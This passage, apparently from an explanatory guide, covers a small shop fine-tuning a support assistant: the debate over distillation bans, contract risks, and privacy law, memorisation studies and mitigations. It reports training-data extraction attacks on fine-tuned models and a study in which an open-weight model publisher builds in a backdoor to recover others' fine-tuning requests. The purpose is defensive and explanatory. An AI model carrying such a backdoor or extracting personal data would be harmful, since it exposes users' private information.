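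The first of the companies' three main arguments is about consent. A customer accepts the contract before receiving any answers, whereas most people who wrote web pages never had a contract with an AI company. This is a real legal difference, but it's a weak moral defence because those people had no chance to refuse.

The second argument, which Anthropic makes, is that distillation lets competitors acquire abilities in a fraction of the time and money needed to develop them. That explains why a company would want the ban, but writers and news organisations say much the same about chatbots that learned from their work and now compete with them for readers.

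The third argument, made by Anthropic, is that models built through illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop people from using AI for bioweapons or cyberattacks. The evidence is mixed. Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, and a company that collects only answers about coding gives the new model no examples of refusals. But Gudibande and colleagues found that imitation models became less toxic when the model they imitated gave careful answers. Whether safeguards carry over probably depends on which answers the new model is trained on and what other safety training it receives.

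The charge of inconsistency is strongest against the claim that learning from someone's published output is theft in itself, because the labs reject that claim when authors make it. The charge is weak against complaints about using fake accounts and evading regional limits, because both break the rules even if nobody trains a model afterwards.

### What a paying developer risks

Nothing in Anthropic's description suggests that it was looking for shops with a support chat. An ordinary app may still resemble an attack in some ways, because it sends the same long instructions thousands of times with questions on a narrow subject. But it uses one account under its real name, and its questions come from real customers and are of little use for training a general model. A developer who generates 50,000 questions in a weekend to collect training answers looks more like an attacker, because those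 questions don't come from customers.

The most immediate risk is losing access. OpenAI can suspend a customer that violates the agreement, and Anthropic can suspend one it reasonably believes has broken its restrictions. For a shop whose customer support depends on the model, a few days' suspension could cost more than fine-tuning would save in a year.

Damages are likely to be smaller. OpenAI's agreement lets it claim indirect losses, such as lost profits, from a customer that breaks the restrictions, but normally limits the total to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. For the lamp shop, with an estimated GPT-6 Sol bill of $70 per month, the limit would be $840. The limit doesn't apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct, so a shop that knowingly ignored the ban might not be able to rely on it. Anthropic's contract also has a 12-month limit. Under both contracts, if a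 customer's forbidden use leads a third party to sue the provider, the customer may have to pay for the provider's defence without limit.

Closing an account may not free a former customer from the restrictions on output. OpenAI's terms don't list those restrictions among the clauses that continue after the contract ends, but a court could decide that they still apply to answers the customer received while the contract was in force. Under Anthropic's terms, any clause that must survive to fulfil its purpose continues after the contract ends.

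The question may also come up years later, when an investor or a buyer of the business asks what the assistant learned from. If the shop has recorded which model wrote each answer, it can remove the doubtful ones, have its employee and a permissively licensed model write replacements, and retrain from the original weights. At the price assumed earlier, retraining would cost $22, far less than the employee's time.

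## What do users have to be told, and can their data be removed later?

If a customer asks the lamp shop to delete her support chat, the shop can remove it from its database and eventually from its backups. But if the shop has already fine-tuned a model on the chat, the weights may still contain parts of it, and the model could repeat them to a stranger. Because deletion can be much harder after training, customers need to be told more before their chats are used for training than they would for ordinary logging.

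### What a fine-tuned model can repeat

Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, added 800 email addresses and phone numbers to a training set of 75,000 other examples, with between one and 50 copies of each. After three passes of LoRA training, they gave each model the text that preceded each address or number and checked whether the model produced it. Llama 3.2 1B did so for 16.4% of the items with five copies, 64.4% of those with ten and 94.7% of those with 20. Gemma 2 2B reached 88.1% at ten copies, while Gemma 3 1B reached only 61.7% at 50. Nearly half of the other training examples asked the model to list the personal data in a text, so a model trained on ordinary support logs might reveal less.

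A second experiment, in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026), used data more like a support chat. The researchers took medical and legal questions from Reddit, gave the askers invented identities, and added tasks such as drafting an email to a doctor. Each invented person appeared in fewer than three conversations on average. The researchers then simulated an attacker who knows only a person's name and can see the probability the model gives each token. The table shows how often the attacker's 50 best guesses included the right answer for the medical data.

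| Personal data | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | 7.88% | 15.85% |
| City | 11.08% | 15.74% |
| Date of birth | 0% | 0.19% |

Many addresses can be guessed from a name, so only the difference between the columns is evidence that the model learned something from the chats. In another test, larger models leaked more. Fine-tuning raised the success rate for email addresses within five guesses by 4.8 percentage points for a 7-billion-parameter model and by 13.8 for one with 14 billion. A rented closed model can leak too. When Furukawa and Oprea fine-tuned Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate within 50 guesses rose from 5.5% to 13.2%. The lamp shop's chat window shows no probabilities, which makes this attack harder, but the attack by Noor and colleagues needed only the model's text.

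Personal data is most at risk in the answers, because SFT trains the model to reproduce those. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tested names that appeared only in the inputs, using 26,306 German hospital reports. Given the 50 tokens before each name, a small Llama model completed one name correctly, both before and after fine-tuning. When also given the first letter, it made 25 correct completions before fine-tuning and 91 after, but these covered only 15 different names each time. When removing personal data, the lamp shop should therefore start with greetings such as "Dear Ms Hall" and any addresses the assistant repeats back to customers.

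### Why small training sets can leak more

Training on a small dataset usually takes several passes, each of which repeats every record. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports near-perfect memorisation after 16 passes with both 200 and 3,200 training examples. Accuracy on new tasks kept improving with more passes, so a developer who tracks only accuracy has no reason to stop early.

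Developers can also repeat personal data by accident. If they turn each reply in a conversation into a separate training example, a phone number from the customer's first message appears in all of them. *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that this kind of repetition increased memorisation in booking assistants. These assistants write an internal summary of the customer's wishes after every message, and the researchers got them to produce these summaries without any conversation. In the 100 summaries ranked most likely to be real, up to 67% of single values, such as names or phone numbers, came from the training data. When the researchers already knew part of a summary, that figure reached 100%. Making one training example from each whole conversation reduces the repetition.

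However, removing duplicates doesn't guarantee safety. Szep and colleagues found that a name's frequency explained less than 24% of the variation in how often they could extract it. Their smallest dataset, with 2,553 reports, leaked less than the large one, perhaps because it contained fewer names. Furukawa and Oprea saw no consistent effect of repetition when each item appeared fewer than ten times.

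The base model can also put users' data at risk. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) describes how the publisher of an open-weight model could build in a backdoor and later recover the requests that others used to fine-tune it. Under ideal conditions for the attacker, this exposed up to 94.9% of the requests.

### Scatter Lab's chatbot

The best-known case involving a small company is that of Scatter Lab, a start-up in Seoul. It ran two apps, Text At and Science of Love, to which people uploaded private KakaoTalk messages to find out how a partner felt about them. In December 2020 it released Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old woman. Users soon noticed that Luda sometimes gave out what looked like real people's names and addresses. Scatter Lab took Luda offline about three weeks after launch.

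In April 2021, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission found that Scatter Lab had trained Luda on about 9.4 billion messages from some 600,000 users without removing names, phone numbers or addresses. The company had also built a database of about 100 million messages written by women in their twenties, from which Luda picked its replies. Luda could therefore reveal personal data by quoting a message, without having memorised anything. The lamp shop would run the same risk if it inserted past replies into the assistant's prompt without removing customers' details.

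The apps' privacy policies had mentioned the development of new services, and Scatter Lab treated logging in as agreement. The commission rejected this, because people who wanted advice about a relationship couldn't have expected Scatter Lab to train a chatbot on their messages. The people they had chatted with hadn't agreed to anything. The commission also found that Scatter Lab had collected data from about 200,000 children under 14 without their parents' consent, had kept the data of former users, and had posted on GitHub 1,431 messages that contained some names and places.

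The penalties came to 103.3 million won, about $93,000 at the time. Losing the product probably cost Scatter Lab more, since it had announced in January that it would destroy Luda's database and the model. Many small apps have a similar line about new services in their privacy policies, and this case shows that it gives them little protection.

### The law in the European Union

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to businesses in the EU and those elsewhere that offer goods or services to people there. A shop that collects personal data must tell people what it will use the data for, on what legal ground, who will receive it and how long it will keep it. The EU's highest court ruled in September 2025 that this duty depends on the position of the company that collects the data. Constantin (2026) explains in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*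 that it doesn't matter whether the recipient could identify anyone. The lamp shop must therefore mention the annotators it hires, even if they never see a name.

Under the principle of purpose limitation, the shop may not use its old logs for a purpose that is incompatible with the one it collected them for. Compatibility depends partly on how closely the two purposes are linked, how sensitive the data is and how the new use could affect customers. Improving the same support assistant is fairly close to the original purpose of answering support questions, while training a product for sale is much further from it. Even if the new purpose is compatible, the shop must tell customers about it before the new use begins. The simplest solution is often to train only on chats that customers started after seeing the new notice.

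The shop also needs a legal ground, usually consent or legitimate interest:

| | Consent | Legitimate interest |
|---|---|---|
| What the shop needs | An active, informed yes from the customer | A written assessment that its interest justifies the use |
| If the customer does nothing | The shop can't train on the chat | The shop may train on the chat |
| If the customer changes her mind | She can withdraw consent at any time | She can object, and the shop must stop unless it has compelling grounds |
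| Main weakness | Few customers may agree, and they may not be typical | It fails if the customer's rights outweigh the shop's interest |

Health details and other sensitive data need an additional justification, such as explicit consent. A lamp shop rarely asks for them, but a customer may mention her poor eyesight when she asks for a brighter lamp.

In its Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, accepted legitimate interest as a possible legal ground for AI training if the developer passes three tests. The interest must be lawful and real, the training must need the personal data, and people's rights must not outweigh the interest. The last test depends partly on what people could reasonably expect. The board suggests safeguards that could help a developer pass it, such as an unconditional opt-out and a reasonable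 delay between collecting data and training on it. For example, the lamp shop could wait a month to give customers time to object.

The board also says that a model counts as anonymous only if the risk of someone extracting personal data from it, or receiving such data by accident, is insignificant. Containing only numbers doesn't automatically make a model anonymous. A model that doubles an attacker's chance of finding an email address would probably fail this test. In that case the GDPR, including the right to deletion, can apply to the model as well as the log. If a company trained a model unlawfully, regulators can order the company to delete the data or the whole model.

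The law may soon become more favourable to developers. In October 2026 the EU's member states agreed on a proposed amendment, Article 88 bis. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), it would expressly allow companies to develop and run AI with personal data on the basis of legitimate interest, without consent. Companies often rely on this ground already, but its legality has been disputed. The privacy group noyb calls the change "digital expropriation". But the member states also refused to narrow the definition of personal data, White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

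None of this is law yet, so a developer who trains a model now has to follow the existing rules. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and that its political camps were still far apart in October.

### The law in the United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a broad ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. In February 2024, FTC staff warned that a company may violate this ban if it starts using consumers' data for AI training and tells them only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms. The warning is the staff's interpretation of existing law, not a new rule. State laws add other rights, including a right to deletion in California, though many of these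 laws apply only to larger businesses.

The FTC has made companies delete models as well as data. Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, used customers' photos to develop face recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Its 2021 settlement required it to delete the former users' photos, along with all models and algorithms it had developed from users' photos and videos. A 2022 settlement over Kurbo, a weight-loss app that had collected children's data without their parents' permission, also required deleting algorithms. Under a similar settlement, the lamp shop would lose the weeks of work it had put into its model, which could cost it more than a modest fine.

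### Data that belongs to another company's customers

Suppose a start-up runs the support assistants of 30 shops. Under the GDPR, each shop is normally the controller, the company that decides why and how to use the data. The start-up is a processor, which may use the data only on the shops' instructions. If it trains its own general model on all 30 shops' chats, it becomes a controller for that purpose. It needs the shops' permission and its own legal ground, and the shops' customers must be told about the training. A shop owner can't consent on the customers' behalf by clicking "I agree".

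A shared model could also reveal one shop's unpublished discounts to another shop's customers. The start-up can avoid this by training a separate LoRA adapter for each shop on only that shop's chats. When a shop's contract ends, the start-up deletes that shop's adapter and data.

The lamp shop is in the opposite position when it sends its customers' messages to a model provider. OpenAI and Anthropic don't train on data from business customers of their APIs by default. Google has the same policy for its paid Gemini API, but outside Europe it may train on data sent through the free version, and human reviewers may read that data. A developer who tests an app on the free version should therefore use invented conversations.

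### What the large providers do in 2026

The rules for ordinary users are looser. According to ABC News' *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google say they store and train on conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, but users can delete chats or change their settings. The companies may keep flagged chats for longer.

Opting out doesn't undo earlier training. When Anthropic introduced its current training setting in August 2025, it explained that turning the setting off keeps stored chats out of future training runs but doesn't affect finished models or runs that have already started. According to OpenAI's help pages, if a user who has opted out rates an answer, OpenAI may still train on the whole conversation. An app that does the same should disclose this next to its rating buttons.

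People may also read the chats. In September 2026 the news site 404 Media revealed that OpenAI pays hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the answers. Constantin reports that the contractors don't see usernames, but sometimes see a summary of what the user has previously used ChatGPT for and where they may live. A filter first removes personal information, though OpenAI acknowledges that the filter can miss uncommon identifiers. OpenAI didn't answer when 404 Media asked where it tells users about this, but pointed to a help page after the story appeared. Anthropic has people review chats from users who have switched on the relevant setting, and Google tells Gemini users that humans review some saved chats.

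The lamp shop could easily be clearer by explaining next to the chat window that employees may read the chat, that the shop will train the assistant on it after 30 days unless the customer objects, and that deleting the chat later takes full effect only when the shop replaces the model.

### Removing names and numbers

The most obvious safeguard is to remove personal data before training. Furukawa and Oprea tested this with Presidio, a free Microsoft tool that replaces personal data with labels such as PERSON. Email addresses were relatively easy to find, but the tool missed nearly half of all place names. It also mistook some medication doses for dates of birth and removed them, which could make a training example useless or dangerous.

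The model then learned to write the labels itself. On tasks that required personal data, such as editing a customer's letter, only 64.3% of its medical answers and 84.8% of its legal answers contained no labels. The model trained on the original data didn't have this problem. A developer could instead replace each name with an invented one and use it consistently throughout the conversation, so that the examples still read like normal letters.

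Even a perfect filter would leave clues in the rest of the text. A message about the chandelier in the only chapel on a small island identifies its writer even without a name. The GDPR still treats such a message as personal data if someone could reasonably work out who wrote it. Filtering lowers the risk, but the shop can't promise customers that their chats are anonymous.

### Differential privacy

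Differential privacy limits how much any one record can influence the trained model. Let D and D′ be two training sets that differ in a single record. A training method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible models,

P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ.

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. At ε = 0.1, having the record in the training set makes any result at most about 1.1 times as likely as it would be without the record, apart from the tiny allowance δ. At ε = 5, the limit is about 148 times.

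At each training step, the usual method first limits how much each example can change the model, which is called clipping. It then adds random noise to the combined change, so that nobody can tell whether a particular example contributed to it.

With ε = 5, Noor and colleagues extracted none of their planted addresses and numbers in 9,600 attempts across four models, even with 50 copies of an item. The mathematical guarantee is much weaker than this result because it applies to single records. For a customer with 20 conversations, it weakens from ε = 5 to ε = 100, which is practically no protection. To keep ε = 5 for each customer, the shop would have to treat all of a customer's conversations as one record or use only one conversation per customer.

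The noise also reduces quality, as these accuracy and F1 scores on the models' own tasks show:

| Model and task | Ordinary fine-tuning | With differential privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, deciding if one sentence follows from another | 78.8% | 47.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B, the same task | 86.5% | 73.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, extracting facts from 2,553 pathology reports | 86.2% | 55.1% |

The first task has three possible answers, so guessing would score about 33%. The third result, from Szep and colleagues, used 26,306 hospital reports and showed a much smaller loss of quality, with a measure of similarity to the correct text falling only from 0.715 to 0.699. The tasks differ, but a larger dataset should lose less quality because the noise is spread over more examples. A small business with a few thousand chats is therefore likely to lose a lot of quality.

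Clipping without noise barely reduces accuracy, but it doesn't reliably reduce leaks. At 20 copies, it cut the share of items that Llama leaked from 94.7% to 38.7%, but at 50 copies Llama leaked every item even with clipping. For Gemma 3, clipping raised the share leaked at 50 copies from 61.7% to 83.3%.

### Retraining without a customer's data

The only certain way to remove a record's influence is to train again without it. This is impractical for a company whose training run costs millions, but the lamp shop already plans to retrain every month, so leaving out the records of customers who asked for deletion adds almost no cost. The GDPR requires a response without undue delay and normally within one month, so a monthly schedule can work if the shop handles requests promptly.

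The new training run must start from the original open-weight model, because last month's version has already learned from the deleted chats. The shop's provenance records show which examples to leave out. The shop should also search the remaining data for the customer's name and address, since the old model may have repeated them in another customer's chat. Finally, it has to delete its backups of older versions of the model.

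A shop that fine-tuned a model at OpenAI can retrain it without a customer's data only until January, when OpenAI stops accepting new training jobs. After that, the shop can only delete the whole fine-tuned model or leave the customer's data in it.

### Unlearning without full retraining

Approximate unlearning changes a trained model so that it becomes less likely to produce certain information. It avoids a full retraining, but nobody can be sure that the information is gone. Szep and colleagues tried two such methods on Llama 3.2 1B. One lowered the probability of personal names, and the other trained the model on preference pairs in which the better text had the names masked. Before unlearning, the model completed an average of 45.6 names correctly across several training runs when given the first letter. The two methods reduced this to 29 and 31, while differential privacy reduced it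 to 27.3. On a model with 8 billion parameters, training on preference pairs cut the number from 48 to 3, but lowering the names' probability had no benefit.

These experiments used different names for unlearning and testing, so they measured whether a model became less likely to reveal names in general. They don't show how well either method removes a particular customer's data.

Data that a model seems to have forgotten can also be recovered. In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models on people's email addresses and then on unrelated text, which made the addresses harder to retrieve. They then fine-tuned the models on the models' own guesses, without using any real addresses. Across six models, this raised the share of addresses they could recover by 6 to 21 percentage points. In one comparison, the share rose from 42% to 63% in a model trained on the addresses,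 but didn't rise in a matching model that hadn't been trained on them. The attack was much less effective after explicit unlearning. An attacker must be able to fine-tune the model, so the risk is greatest when a developer publishes the weights.

For a small developer, retraining is usually cheaper and more reliable than unlearning. Either way, the developer can check for leaks by inventing 100 customers with email addresses that can't be guessed from their names. The developer puts 50 of them into the training data, then tries to get the model to reveal all 100 addresses. If the model reveals more of the 50 that were included than of the 50 that were left out, it is probably leaking real customers' data too. If it reveals none, a small leak is still possible, because 50 customers are a small sample.
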